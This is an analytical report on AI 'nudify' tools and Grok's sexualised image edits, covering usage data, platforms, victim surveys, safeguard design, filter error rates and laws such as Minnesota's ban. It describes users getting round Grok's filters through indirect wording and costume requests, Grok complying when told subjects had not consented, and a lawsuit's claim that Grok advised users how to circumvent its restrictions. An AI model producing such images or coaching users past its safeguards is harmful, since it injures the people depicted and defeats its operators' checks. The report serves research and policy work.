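General AI systems have not replaced dedicated undressing services, which were still busy after Grok and others became able to do much the same job. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 websites where a user could upload a photo of a real person and get back a nude picture or video. Together they drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest drew 9 million. The institute, a London research organisation, did its monitoring between December 2025 and March 2026, during and after the Grok surge. It is harder to establish whether the total amount of abuse has grown, because nobody has measured both kinds of tool in the same way over time.

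### A market that kept its customers

Lakatos counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023, so traffic seems to have grown by two-thirds. But the average fell from about 700,000 visitors per provider to about 220,000 per site, which suggests that some of the rise comes from the institute counting more sites. The institute also included face swappers and general photo editors that lacked safeguards and were recommended for undressing in online guides, and some visitors to those sites presumably wanted something harmless.

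Counts that follow the same sites over time are more reliable. Indicator found that ten of the leading undressing sites it tracks received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. These figures predate the Grok surge, so they can't show whether it drew customers away from these sites.

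Cui and colleagues cite an earlier audit of 20 undressing sites by Cassidy Gibson and colleagues. Customers only had to upload a photo and click, and some sites would also put the person in sexual positions. The cheapest charged $0.06 an image. By 2025, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users via Apple, Google, Meta*, more and more services could also turn one photo into a short explicit video. Grok refused to show full nudity in its public replies, which is probably one reason these services kept their customers.

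Revenue estimates cover different things. In July 2025 Indicator put the undressing economy at up to $36 million a year. Ding and colleagues cite the Tech Transparency Project's figure of $117 million for the apps it found in the Apple and Google stores, which includes money from people who made harmless videos. Those apps had 705 million downloads and earned about 17 cents per download, so most users probably never paid.

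### What people on 4chan use, and whom they target

A dedicated service may be a thin layer over a general model. Ding and colleagues note that undressing sites advertise that they use generative AI but don't name the model, and they know of no study that has traced the models behind the sites. It is therefore impossible to list which services run on a general model such as Stable Diffusion and which run on one their owners built.

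The evidence about hobbyists is better. Cui and colleagues studied 4chan's Adult Requests board, where one user posts a photo and asks for a nude and another user makes it. In threads posted between 27 January and 8 March 2026, they identified 24,105 sexual images and videos, about a third of them videos. The main sources were Stable Diffusion and Flux for images and Wan and Hunyuan for videos, all of which anyone can download.

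Users had shared two step-by-step guides. One explained how to make sexual images of a chosen person, and the other was an ordinary tutorial for Wan that mostly explained how to cut the time needed to make a clip from 50 minutes to 5 on a home computer. Users also posted links to undressing sites and to general services, including Grok and Meta AI. The researchers didn't measure how many images came from these services. They also couldn't identify the model behind images in which only the clothing had changed. Chatbots make this kind of edit, so the figures may understate the role of closed systems.

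The researchers report that 55.8% of the material showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier research covered a site that allowed only celebrities as targets. The requests are better evidence of what users want. About three-quarters of the 16,876 requests were for people who were not celebrities, even though the researchers counted an influencer with just over 10,000 followers as a celebrity. Some users who made the images asked requesters for the woman's name and how they knew her.

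Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found a similar pattern on the same board before the Grok surge. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), they read 1,000 opening posts from November 2024 to September 2025 and found that 86% were requests for AI-made sexual images. Most of the requests seemed to be for images of private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. The shift towards people the users knew therefore began before Grok offered public bikini edits on a large scale. Tools that need only one photo, which open models and undressing sites both offered, are a more likely cause than Grok's edits.

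### Eleven supporting technologies

Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind these images into 11 kinds, which play five roles.

| Role | Technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets | Web image collections that include pornography |
| Creation | Generative AI models | Stable Diffusion, Flux |
| Creation | Generative AI interfaces | Undressing sites, chatbots |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | X, MrDeepFakes |
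| Discovery | Deepfake creation communities | Telegram groups, 4chan |
| Discovery | Search engines | Google, Bing |
| Discovery | Advertising platforms | Instagram |
| Discovery | App stores | Apple's App Store, Google Play |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms | GitHub, Hugging Face |
| Infrastructure | Critical service providers | Hosting and sign-in services |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Card companies, cryptocurrency services |

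Many undressing sites rely on other companies' services. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 sites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Customers could sign in to 53 of the sites with a Google account.

Payments to undressing services are hard to cut off. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, many undressing sites display the logos of familiar payment companies to reassure customers but often route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Most Telegram undressing bots accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through Apple's and Google's stores.

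### App stores

Apple and Google ban undressing apps, and both removed dozens after the Tech Transparency Project's report in January 2026. In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still easily found such apps in both stores by searching for common terms. By early June the companies had removed 43 more that Indicator had flagged, and the institute's searches that month no longer returned any.

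But on 17 July Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, reported that the two companies had received cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps. In November three US senators wrote to both companies, citing new research that such apps were widely available and had brought in more than $100 million. U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) describes a common tactic in which a developer gets a harmless app through review, then adds an undressing feature in an update. An app store that checks only the first version will miss the change. The institute's June searches may also have missed apps that avoided the usual terms.

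### Adverts on Meta's platforms

In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, a group of undressing apps, to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Undressing tools were still advertised on Meta's platforms after the lawsuit. Indicator found at least 9,156 adverts for 11 of them that autumn, and Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports another 4,431 from 4 December onwards. Some of the later adverts seemed to lead to scams that never produced the promised nudes, so the number of adverts doesn't reliably show how many tools work.

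Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that Meta had eventually removed 85.7% of the more than 11,000 adverts audited, though the adverts had reached millions of users. At least 5,909 of them promoted web addresses or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Blocking those addresses and publishers would have stopped about half of the adverts without new detection technology.

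Patane found that advertisers had adapted too, replacing words like "undress" with "spicy" or "naughty", and that some sites contained code to show automated checkers a harmless page. One network of Facebook pages advertised four different services, which suggests someone was running adverts for hire.

### Search engines and gateway sites

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 52.4% of visits to the ten most popular sites were direct (people typed the address or used a bookmark). Another 25% came from search engines, 16.1% from links on other sites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display adverts. These sites would keep most of their visitors if every advert were removed. But the figures don't cover phone apps, and some direct visitors may have first learned of a site from an advert.

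Sellers work hard to appear in search results. Patane found spam documents promoting undressing services on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Someone had also used Blackbox.ai, a general AI platform, to write promotional articles that were "ready to rank on Google", and the chats then appeared in search results.

Searching for a woman by name can also lead to the tools. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament between 26 and 30 September 2026. For 22 members they found "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing tool next to the politician's portrait, biography or social media accounts.

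Of the 50 members counted as affected, only eight, all women, appeared in sexualised images that were online at the time. The rest were counted because of gateway pages, forum requests or leftover search results, some of which may never have led to an image. Forty-six of the 50 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Wyden's office cites research by the American Sunlight Project, a US campaign group, that found sexual deepfakes of about one in six women in Congress.

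On 2 December 2026, the day the EU ban began to apply, the European Commission sent information requests to Google Play, the App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they keep users, including children, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission says app stores are often the main route to these apps. SCL's *European Commission scrutinises child protection protocols under Digital Services Act* describes an earlier request that asked Apple and Google a similar question. These requests oblige the companies to explain themselves but don't require them to remove anything.

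### What happened when sites closed

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025, saying a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn service. About a week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and examined what happened on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

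They needed an estimate of what would have happened without the shock. For each section that hosted deepfakes, they combined ordinary pornography sections of the same site into a comparison series:

Ŷ_t = w_1·Y_1t + w_2·Y_2t + … + w_J·Y_Jt

Y_jt is the number of posts in ordinary section j in week t. The weights w are positive, add up to 1, and make the combination follow the deepfake section as closely as possible before the shock. The estimated effect is the gap after the shock between the deepfake section's actual number of posts and Ŷ_t. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as though it had been the affected one, then ranked all the sections by how far they departed from their comparison series.

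| Section | Average gap, posts a week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Activity rose in the three sections with the clearest results and changed little in the other two. Some of the increase may have come from people who had left MrDeepFakes, but they can't account for all of it. Over 23 weeks, Website A gained about 111 newly active contributors a week above the estimate, or roughly 2,550 in all, while MrDeepFakes had 1,880 contributors in total.

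The results are weaker evidence that the closure caused the increase. On Website A, deepfake posts began to pull ahead of the comparison series in mid-March, before either event. Better AI tools could also have contributed, and Alibaba had released Wan as an open model in late February. The comparison series can't account for such tools, because they would increase deepfake posts without affecting ordinary pornography. The study does show that closing the best-known site, with a new law about to take effect, produced no visible fall in deepfake posts elsewhere.

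Deleted models also come back. Cui and colleagues found that 98.7% of the sexual models shared on the 4chan board were available from a single archive, which keeps copies of models that other sites have removed. At least 63% of the archive's models had been deleted from their original site at least once. Search results can also remain after a site closes. Nearly four months after authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026, Shultz and colleagues still found Google results from it for ten members of the European Parliament.

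### How many people are victims?

The largest estimate comes from a survey of children in 11 countries by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of groups that fight child sexual exploitation. UNICEF estimates that sexual deepfakes have victimised up to 1.2 million children, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. In the United States, Thorn found in 2025 that 6% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been targets. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 15% of public high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone at their school.

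These surveys are much better evidence of scale than press reports. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report that found nearly 90 schools and 600 affected students worldwide. That number of students is one two-thousandth of UNICEF's figure. Most children don't take such cases to a journalist, and many schools would rather keep them quiet. Surveys miss cases too, because some children don't know that a fake of them exists and others may not want to say so.

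None of these surveys can show the effect of the Grok surge. Thorn and the Center for Democracy and Technology ran their surveys before it, and UNICEF published its figure in February 2026, only weeks afterwards. The surveys also used different questions and sampled different groups, so their percentages don't form a trend.

The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, against 13 in 2024. Such a steep rise is hard to explain by better searching alone, and it coincided with the arrival of capable video models. But the count covers only videos that the charity's analysts came across, and some of them may not show an identifiable child. It also doesn't separate videos made with general services from those made with downloaded models or dedicated tools.

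### Replacement or addition?

Suppose that D₁ is the number of abusive images that dedicated tools make now, G is the number that general systems make, and D₀ is the number that dedicated tools would have made if general systems had never gained the ability. The number of images that the move has added is

G − (D₀ − D₁)

If everyone who used Grok would otherwise have gone to an undressing site, D₀ − D₁ equals G and the move has added nothing. If none of them would have, all of G is new. Researchers have rough estimates of G for a few weeks of Grok's public replies and can infer something about D₁ from website traffic, but nobody can observe D₀.

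People switching from dedicated apps can't explain most of the winter surge, since Grok's output in early January was many times that of the leading undressing sites. There was also unmet demand, which a chatbot can serve without relying on volunteers with powerful graphics cards. On the 4chan board, only 22.6% of requests got a matching response. The researchers' software probably missed some, but thousands of people still seem to have asked for an image and received nothing.

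Requests on 4chan don't appear to have collapsed after the surge either. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data work out at about 10,300 posts a week on the board up to September 2025, and Cui and colleagues' at about 13,700 a week in early 2026. The two teams collected their data differently, so the increase may not be real, but a mass move to chatbots would probably have caused a visible drop. Grok also recommended undressing sites to people who asked about them, which may have sent those sites customers. If so, D₁ could be higher than D₀, and the move would have added more than Grok's own images.

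The number of images can grow without harm growing in proportion, because images differ in how explicit they are and how many people see them. Many of Grok's edits showed women in bikinis, while undressing sites sell full nudity and sex scenes, which most people would regard as worse. But Grok's replies were public, whereas a man who makes a nude may keep it to himself.

Better data could narrow the uncertainty. Daily traffic to a fixed group of undressing sites, from before the surge until after X restricted Grok on 9 January, would show whether visits fell while Grok was permissive and recovered after the restriction. The published figures are monthly totals or averages over several months, and the list of sites changes between studies. Measuring private use of chatbots would require the companies to release their own counts. Repeating the Thorn or UNICEF surveys with the same questions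 would show whether more children became victims after the winter of 2025-26 than before it, even if few of them knew which tool had been used.

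## How well do safeguards work in a general system?

xAI, OpenAI and Google run their image models on their own servers, so each company can stop an abusive edit at several points between the user's message and the finished picture. Filtering the training data doesn't reliably remove the ability to undress people, so these later checks have to do most of the work. All of them miss some abuse, and most also stop people who wanted something lawful. Photo editors rarely ask for the kind of consent check that voice services use, so they have to judge a request without knowing whether the person pictured agreed.

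### From the request to the finished picture

The language model that reads a user's message can refuse the request. Companies train models to turn down some requests, and they add a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This is the most flexible check because the model can use everything the user has said. If a man writes that the woman in the photo is a colleague who would hate the result, the model can refuse on that basis even if each word is harmless.

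But the model's decision depends on the company's instructions. According to FindLaw, a lawsuit reproduces Grok's instructions from November 2025, which included "assume good intent". That suits a novelist asking for a violent scene, but it also gives the benefit of the doubt to a user who uploads a stranger's photo. Models are inconsistent too. One that refuses a request nine times in ten will comply about once if a user asks ten times, so the company has to detect repeated attempts as well.

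A separate program can check the words of a request. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on its Grok investigation, says that xAI used classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, to look for key words such as "child". Simple word checks can stop a lot of abuse because abusers copy each other. More than half of the requests that CIR collected on 7 January used similar or repeated phrases whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone.

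Word checks fail when users switch to indirect wording, which X and xAI told the commissioner people did in late December. According to a complaint quoted by CyberScoop, such requests will keep getting through while the model keeps the underlying ability. Sometimes the text of a request gives no clue. In 28% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user wanted a particular costume and typically supplied a second picture to show it. Three-quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of change, such as a new outfit and a new pose, each of which might look harmless alone. A check of only the latest message will miss the combined effect.

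The company can also use software to estimate whether an uploaded photo shows a real person, but most lawful uploads also show real people, so a positive result can only trigger stricter rules. Software can estimate age too, though a face doesn't reveal whether someone is 17 or 19. To catch most older teenagers, a company has to treat many young adults as children. Grok's website failed even in a clear case in early January, when a CIR employee uploaded a childhood photo of themselves and got back a version in a bikini.

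xAI also compares files with hash lists, which hold digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. These catch copies of images that investigators have already found. They can't catch an ordinary school photo that someone is about to alter, or an image that the model has just made.

An output check examines the picture before the user sees it, so the wording of the request doesn't matter. It works well for nudity but poorly for milder edits, because a picture of a woman in a swimsuit looks the same whether she wore it or a user added it. Comparing the result with the original photo helps because it shows how much clothing was removed. Fontana and colleagues had their detection model make this comparison. On X, the check also has to finish before Grok posts its reply.

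Account limits work against people who abuse the system repeatedly. In the Grok sample, 839 users made the 1,526 confirmed requests, and the 170 who appeared more than once made 56% of them. If X had suspended every user after their first confirmed request, it could have prevented at most 687 requests, or 45%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's replies and some users who appeared once probably made other requests. Banned users can open new accounts, though CIR points out that this is harder when an account needs billing details. Users can get around country blocks by disguising their location, and the feature stays available everywhere else.

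Reporting helps only after the image exists, and X has a poor record of acting on reports. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which X removed no non-consensual sexual content within three weeks of it being reported, but acted quickly on copyright complaints about such material. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), almost 30% of the child images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found were still on X a week or more after being flagged.

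Reports to the police can fail for lack of detail. American companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center has said that more than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable because they lacked key information (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). A lawsuit alleges that a Wyoming man made about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos with Grok, and that the company failed in its duty to report suspected child exploitation (Michigan Public, 2026). If the allegation is true, a limit on sexual images per account would have flagged him much earlier.

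The last safeguard is to mark the file with a watermark or a record of its origin, which can help other platforms recognise an AI-made picture and help investigators trace it. Neither mark prevents the edit, and a screenshot removes the record of origin. A nude labelled as AI-made can still humiliate the person it shows.

People can also try to protect photos before posting them by adding noise, too faint to see, that is meant to make later edits fail. *BODYBENCH* (2026) tested such methods against undressing. They assume that an abuser will repaint a particular area of the photo, and the more the area actually repainted differed from the assumed one, the closer the results came to those for an unprotected photo. Someone who posts a photo can't control how a stranger will edit it, and the noise doesn't protect photos already online.

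### What small error rates mean at scale

Suppose people make 600,000 edits a day with a general photo editor, and 1% of them, or 6,000, are abusive. The company installs a filter that catches 95% of the abuse and wrongly blocks 2% of lawful edits:

Abusive edits blocked: 0.95 × 6,000 = 5,700, so 300 get through

Lawful edits blocked: 0.02 × 594,000 = 11,880

Share of blocked edits that are abusive: 5,700 ÷ (5,700 + 11,880) ≈ 32%

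About two-thirds of the people whom this filter stops have done nothing wrong, although it is right about 98% of the time. Lawful edits outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the larger group produces more mistakes than the smaller group has cases. In general, if p is the share of edits that are abusive, c the share of abuse that the filter catches and w the share of lawful edits that it wrongly blocks, then the share of blocked edits that are abusive is

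c·p ÷ [c·p + w·(1 − p)]

| Abusive share of 600,000 edits | Abusive edits let through | Lawful edits blocked | Abusive share of blocked edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 11,880 | 32% |
| 3% | 900 | 11,640 | 59% |
| 25% | 7,500 | 9,000 | 94% |

These error rates are realistic. They are close to the ones OpenAI reported for Sora's filters on sexual videos of real people. The detector that Fontana and colleagues used on Grok's images flagged 2,643 conversations, and a person confirmed abuse in 1,526 of them, or 58%. The researchers found abuse in 3% of conversations, and the table's figure for that share is close to 58%. The detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the conversations without confirmed abuse.

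The detector's misses are harder to measure. The researchers checked 100 conversations that it had not flagged and, judging by their published scores, it had missed one. If one in every 100 unflagged conversations across the whole sample was a miss, the detector would have missed about 470 cases, nearly a quarter of all the abuse. One case is too few to establish the rate, but a filter that looks almost perfect in a small test can still miss hundreds of images.

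A stricter filter lets less abuse through but blocks more lawful edits. If the company raised its catch rate from 95% to 99% and the share of lawful edits it blocked rose from 2% to 6%, the filter would let through 60 abusive edits a day and block 35,640 lawful ones. It would block 99 more lawful edits for each additional abusive edit it stopped.

A second filter helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two filters that each catch 80% of abuse would together catch 96% if their misses were unrelated. In practice they often miss the same requests, because asking for a small change of clothing can get past both a text check and an image check.

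Human review of blocked requests would correct many errors. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each of the 17,580 blocked edits in the first example would need about 98 hours, so 12 or 13 reviewers could handle a day's total. A large company could afford that, but reviewers would see customers' private photos and still couldn't tell whether the person pictured had agreed.

This trade-off doesn't arise with a dedicated undressing site. Nearly all its requests are abusive, so a government can close the whole site without taking anything of value from lawful users. In early January, Grok was closer to that situation than a photo editor normally is. Given how many of its public images were sexualised, a quarter is a cautious guess at the share of its edit requests that were abusive. At that rate, 94% of the edits blocked by the example filter would have been abusive, so the effect on lawful users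 was a weak reason for delay.

### What happened when X restricted Grok

xAI had rated the risk low. In an assessment made before the surge, it treated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its existing safeguards, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. It had not assessed Grok's public account separately, reasoning that the account was only another way to reach the same features. X and xAI say that they began responding on 28 December. The main restrictions came 11 days later.

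| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Image generation for paying subscribers only | Grok's public account on X |
| 8 January, according to xAI | Refusal of requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | Grok's public account |
| 14 January | No edits showing real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Grok's public account, worldwide |
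| 14 January | Blocks on images of real people in bikinis or underwear where these are illegal | X and Grok, by country |
| 14 January, according to xAI | The refusals introduced on 8 January | The private Grok chat inside X, and Grok's own app and website |
| By June | No images or videos from the Imagine section for free users, and a limit in the chat section | Grok's own app and website |

The number of public images fell quickly, and Conger and colleagues found that the subscribers-only rule had reduced it significantly. OpenClassActions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI*, which summarises a lawsuit, cites an estimate of about 1,500 sexualised images an hour from subscribers on 9 January, or 22% of the 6,700 an hour that Oh had counted a few days earlier. According to AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22% of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.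 The two hourly estimates may not have used the same method, but the figures together suggest that subscribers carried on much as before and most other users didn't pay to subscribe.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire then fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, which the subscribers-only rule can't explain. Most of the drop came before X announced its clothing rule, which fits xAI's account that it began refusing such requests on 8 January. Restricting access appears to have reduced the number of images, while filtering appears to have changed what the remaining ones showed.

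The filters on Grok's public account still had gaps. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to identify two workarounds that people were using to make child abuse material with Grok. After the clothing rule, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the February and March cases, only 5% of requests were to put someone in swimwear, while 54% were for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny or maid costume. A rule that gives bikinis as its example won't stop many of these requests unless the filter also checks what the edit is for.

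The private versions of Grok stayed more permissive. CIR found that the website required no login, bank card or proof of age. Dupré writes that WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge reported on 15 January that the app and website still generated photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had applied the same protections to both the day before, so either that statement was wrong or the protections failed at once. The Entertainment Law Review notes that the Associated Press could still make non-consensual images from a free X account in California, although free accounts were supposed to have lost the feature on Grok's public account.

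Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, ran the most detailed repeat test. They gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another, asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and told it that the subjects had not agreed. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the test, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* is a fuller version of the same story.

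| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had also said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. A word check should have caught many of these requests. The fall between the rounds may mean that xAI had improved its filters, but there were so few requests that the difference could easily be due to chance. Not all the refusals show that a safeguard worked. Some were generic error messages or pictures of a different, apparently invented person, and Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

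In March X told the Canadian commissioner that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner noted that X had not given the original total. xAI had no reliable way to count harmful images made in Grok's own app and website, so it could not have shown that its changes there worked. Fontana and colleagues found abuse throughout their study period. It made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations in most days' samples and just over 6% on one day.

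By June xAI had improved its detection of requests to alter clothing and of images of minors, and it was testing a system that would use more of the context. The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their protections worked. The companies declined but promised quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner concluded that they had not shown that the safeguards were effective. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found such images still publicly available from Grok Imagine, and that xAI later removed the links.

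How well Grok's filters work in late 2026 is in dispute. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and the company formerly called xAI. According to The Record, the states claim that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and "even advises users how to circumvent" its own restrictions. The company replied that it had tightened Grok's protections, which are designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people". That wording doesn't cover the bikini edits that people asked for in January. The courts have not yet ruled.

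### How other systems compared

The Reuters reporters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. This is the clearest side-by-side comparison of general systems on sexualised requests about real people, and it shows that a company can refuse blatant requests and still offer image editing.

The Reuters test used easy cases, though, because the reporters said outright that the subjects had not consented, which an abuser has no reason to mention. In December, WIRED had found bikini edits that got past ChatGPT's and Gemini's filters. Reuters also sent no harmless requests, so a system that refuses everything would pass. A proper benchmark would pair each abusive request with a similar lawful one, such as a customer's request to try on a swimsuit, and report how often each system allows the abusive requests and refuses the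 lawful ones. OpenAI published both rates for Sora, but a company's test of its own filters doesn't allow a comparison with its rivals.

### What filters block by mistake

The best-documented filtering mistakes come from services that check uploaded photos rather than from image editors, but both kinds of filter have to distinguish nudity from abuse. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although its rules allowed such pictures. Facebook once removed a photo of the Venus of Willendorf, a figurine about 30,000 years old, and later apologised. In 2023 Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested commercial image classifiers for The Guardian and found that they tended to rate pictures of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of men. Microsoft's classifier rated a photo demonstrating a breast examination as 82% likely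 to be explicitly sexual. Women are the main targets of undressing, and they would probably also make up most of the lawful users whom an undressing filter blocks.

X's clothing rule blocks some lawful edits by design because it covers all real people. It stops a woman from seeing herself in a swimsuit before buying it, and it stops adult performers who had been editing their own pictures. The rule is simple to apply because it doesn't depend on consent, which Grok has no way of checking.

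A wrongly refused edit usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while an abusive image can harm a victim for years, so a company can reasonably accept many wrongful refusals for each abusive image it stops. Mistakes do more harm when the penalty is more than a refusal. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. Google closed his account and did not restore it even after the police had cleared him. In the worked example, two-thirds of the blocked edits were lawful, so it is reasonable to use a filter like that to refuse requests, but very bad to use it to report people to the police.

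### Do open models make these efforts pointless?

Some people argue that safeguards on commercial services achieve little because users can turn to open-weight models. Ding and colleagues report that users have adapted Stable Diffusion and Flux into tens of thousands of variants meant for making intimate images. On this view, a refusal from ChatGPT only sends a determined abuser elsewhere, while the filter inconveniences lawful users.

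The timing of the Grok surge is evidence against this. Stable Diffusion had been free to download since 2022, and undressing sites were easy to find, yet millions of sexualised images appeared on X only when people could get one by replying to a post. Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that earlier undressing tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". Someone who makes a nude on a home computer also has to find an audience for it, and Grok's public replies provided one.

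The effect of the subscribers-only rule also suggests that most of the people making these images weren't determined. If they had been, many would have paid, and the number of public images would have fallen less. Some of them probably moved to Grok's website, which was still free, so the fall in public images overstates the fall in all images. But a private picture does less harm than one that the victim's followers can see. Determined abusers don't necessarily use open models. If the Wyoming allegations are true, a man made thousands of explicit images with a commercial chatbot.

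The argument is stronger for organised groups such as the one on 4chan, which already rely mainly on open models. Better filters on Grok or ChatGPT would barely affect them. The argument will also apply to more people as open models become easier to run.

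## Do bans on dedicated tools reach general systems?

Companies choose how strict their filters are unless a law sets a minimum. A law banning undressing tools has to define them, which is easy for a site that sells only fake nudes but hard for a photo editor with many uses. A definition based on purpose will probably leave out the editor, while one based on capability may cover every program that can paint realistic skin.

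Lawmakers have three main options. They can ban the tool. They can ban the act, such as making a nude image of someone without consent, whatever tool the person used. Or they can give people a right in their own face and voice and let them sue anyone who copies either.

### Bans that depend on purpose

Governments can sometimes use existing laws against the operators of dedicated tools. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites under laws that included California's ban on unfair business practices. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months, and they openly advertised their purpose. By summer 2025 one company had agreed to pay $100,000, and ten sites were offline or no longer open to Californians.

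Later laws were written for such operators. California's AB 621, passed in 2025, covers services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes, and a company that keeps supplying one after receiving notice can also be liable. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026) groups AB 621 with Texas's SB 441 as measures against the operators of undressing services. SB 441 also makes it a crime for an individual to create an intimate deepfake without consent, but Ding and colleagues note that it exempts providers and developers of publicly accessible AI software.

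Tennessee has two laws aimed at tools. Its ELVIS Act of 2024, which the music industry backed, protects people's voices as well as their names and pictures. It allows suits against anyone who supplies a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, if the supplier knows that the person has not authorised it. A model trained and sold to sing like one star fits this description. ElevenLabs' service probably doesn't, because it copies whichever voice the customer uploads. The state's 2025 law on sexual images also has a purpose test, based on what the tool was designed to do.

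Arkansas's law instead depends on what people have done with a tool and whether it had reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues point out that an undressing app nobody has used yet could break Tennessee's law, but the Arkansas attorney general would have no case until someone had made an image with it.

### Minnesota bans the result

Minnesota's ban, the first outright one in the United States, took effect on 1 August 2026 and applies regardless of a service's purpose. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user nudify an image with it, or nudify one for the user. Nudifying means making a picture show an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to that identifiable person.

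The definition has no exception for consent, so a service would be in breach even if a woman used it to undress a photo of herself. The act also offers no defence for companies with good filters, although a court might decide that a company doesn't "allow" something it has tried hard to prevent.

The ban exempts only services that need the user's "technical skill". *Act Summary*, the official summary (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), describes this as a person substantially applying technological or artistic skill while directing and controlling the output. A retoucher who paints a nude by hand in Photoshop would be outside the ban, but a user who types one sentence into an AI editor would not.

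The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can claim up to three times their actual damages, and punitive damages. The act also bans advertising such a service, but it leaves intact Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for much of what their users post.

The bill passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House's *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The civil liberties group ACLU of Minnesota also supported it in *HF 1606* (2026), although the ACLU often opposes restrictions on speech.

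xAI sued in late July, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The company told the court that a service whose users made 100,000 banned images could owe "an eye-popping $50 billion", and that it would have to cut back Grok's editing features, as The Next Web (2026) reports. The sum is correct as a maximum, since 100,000 × $500,000 is $50 billion, but a court could impose far less.

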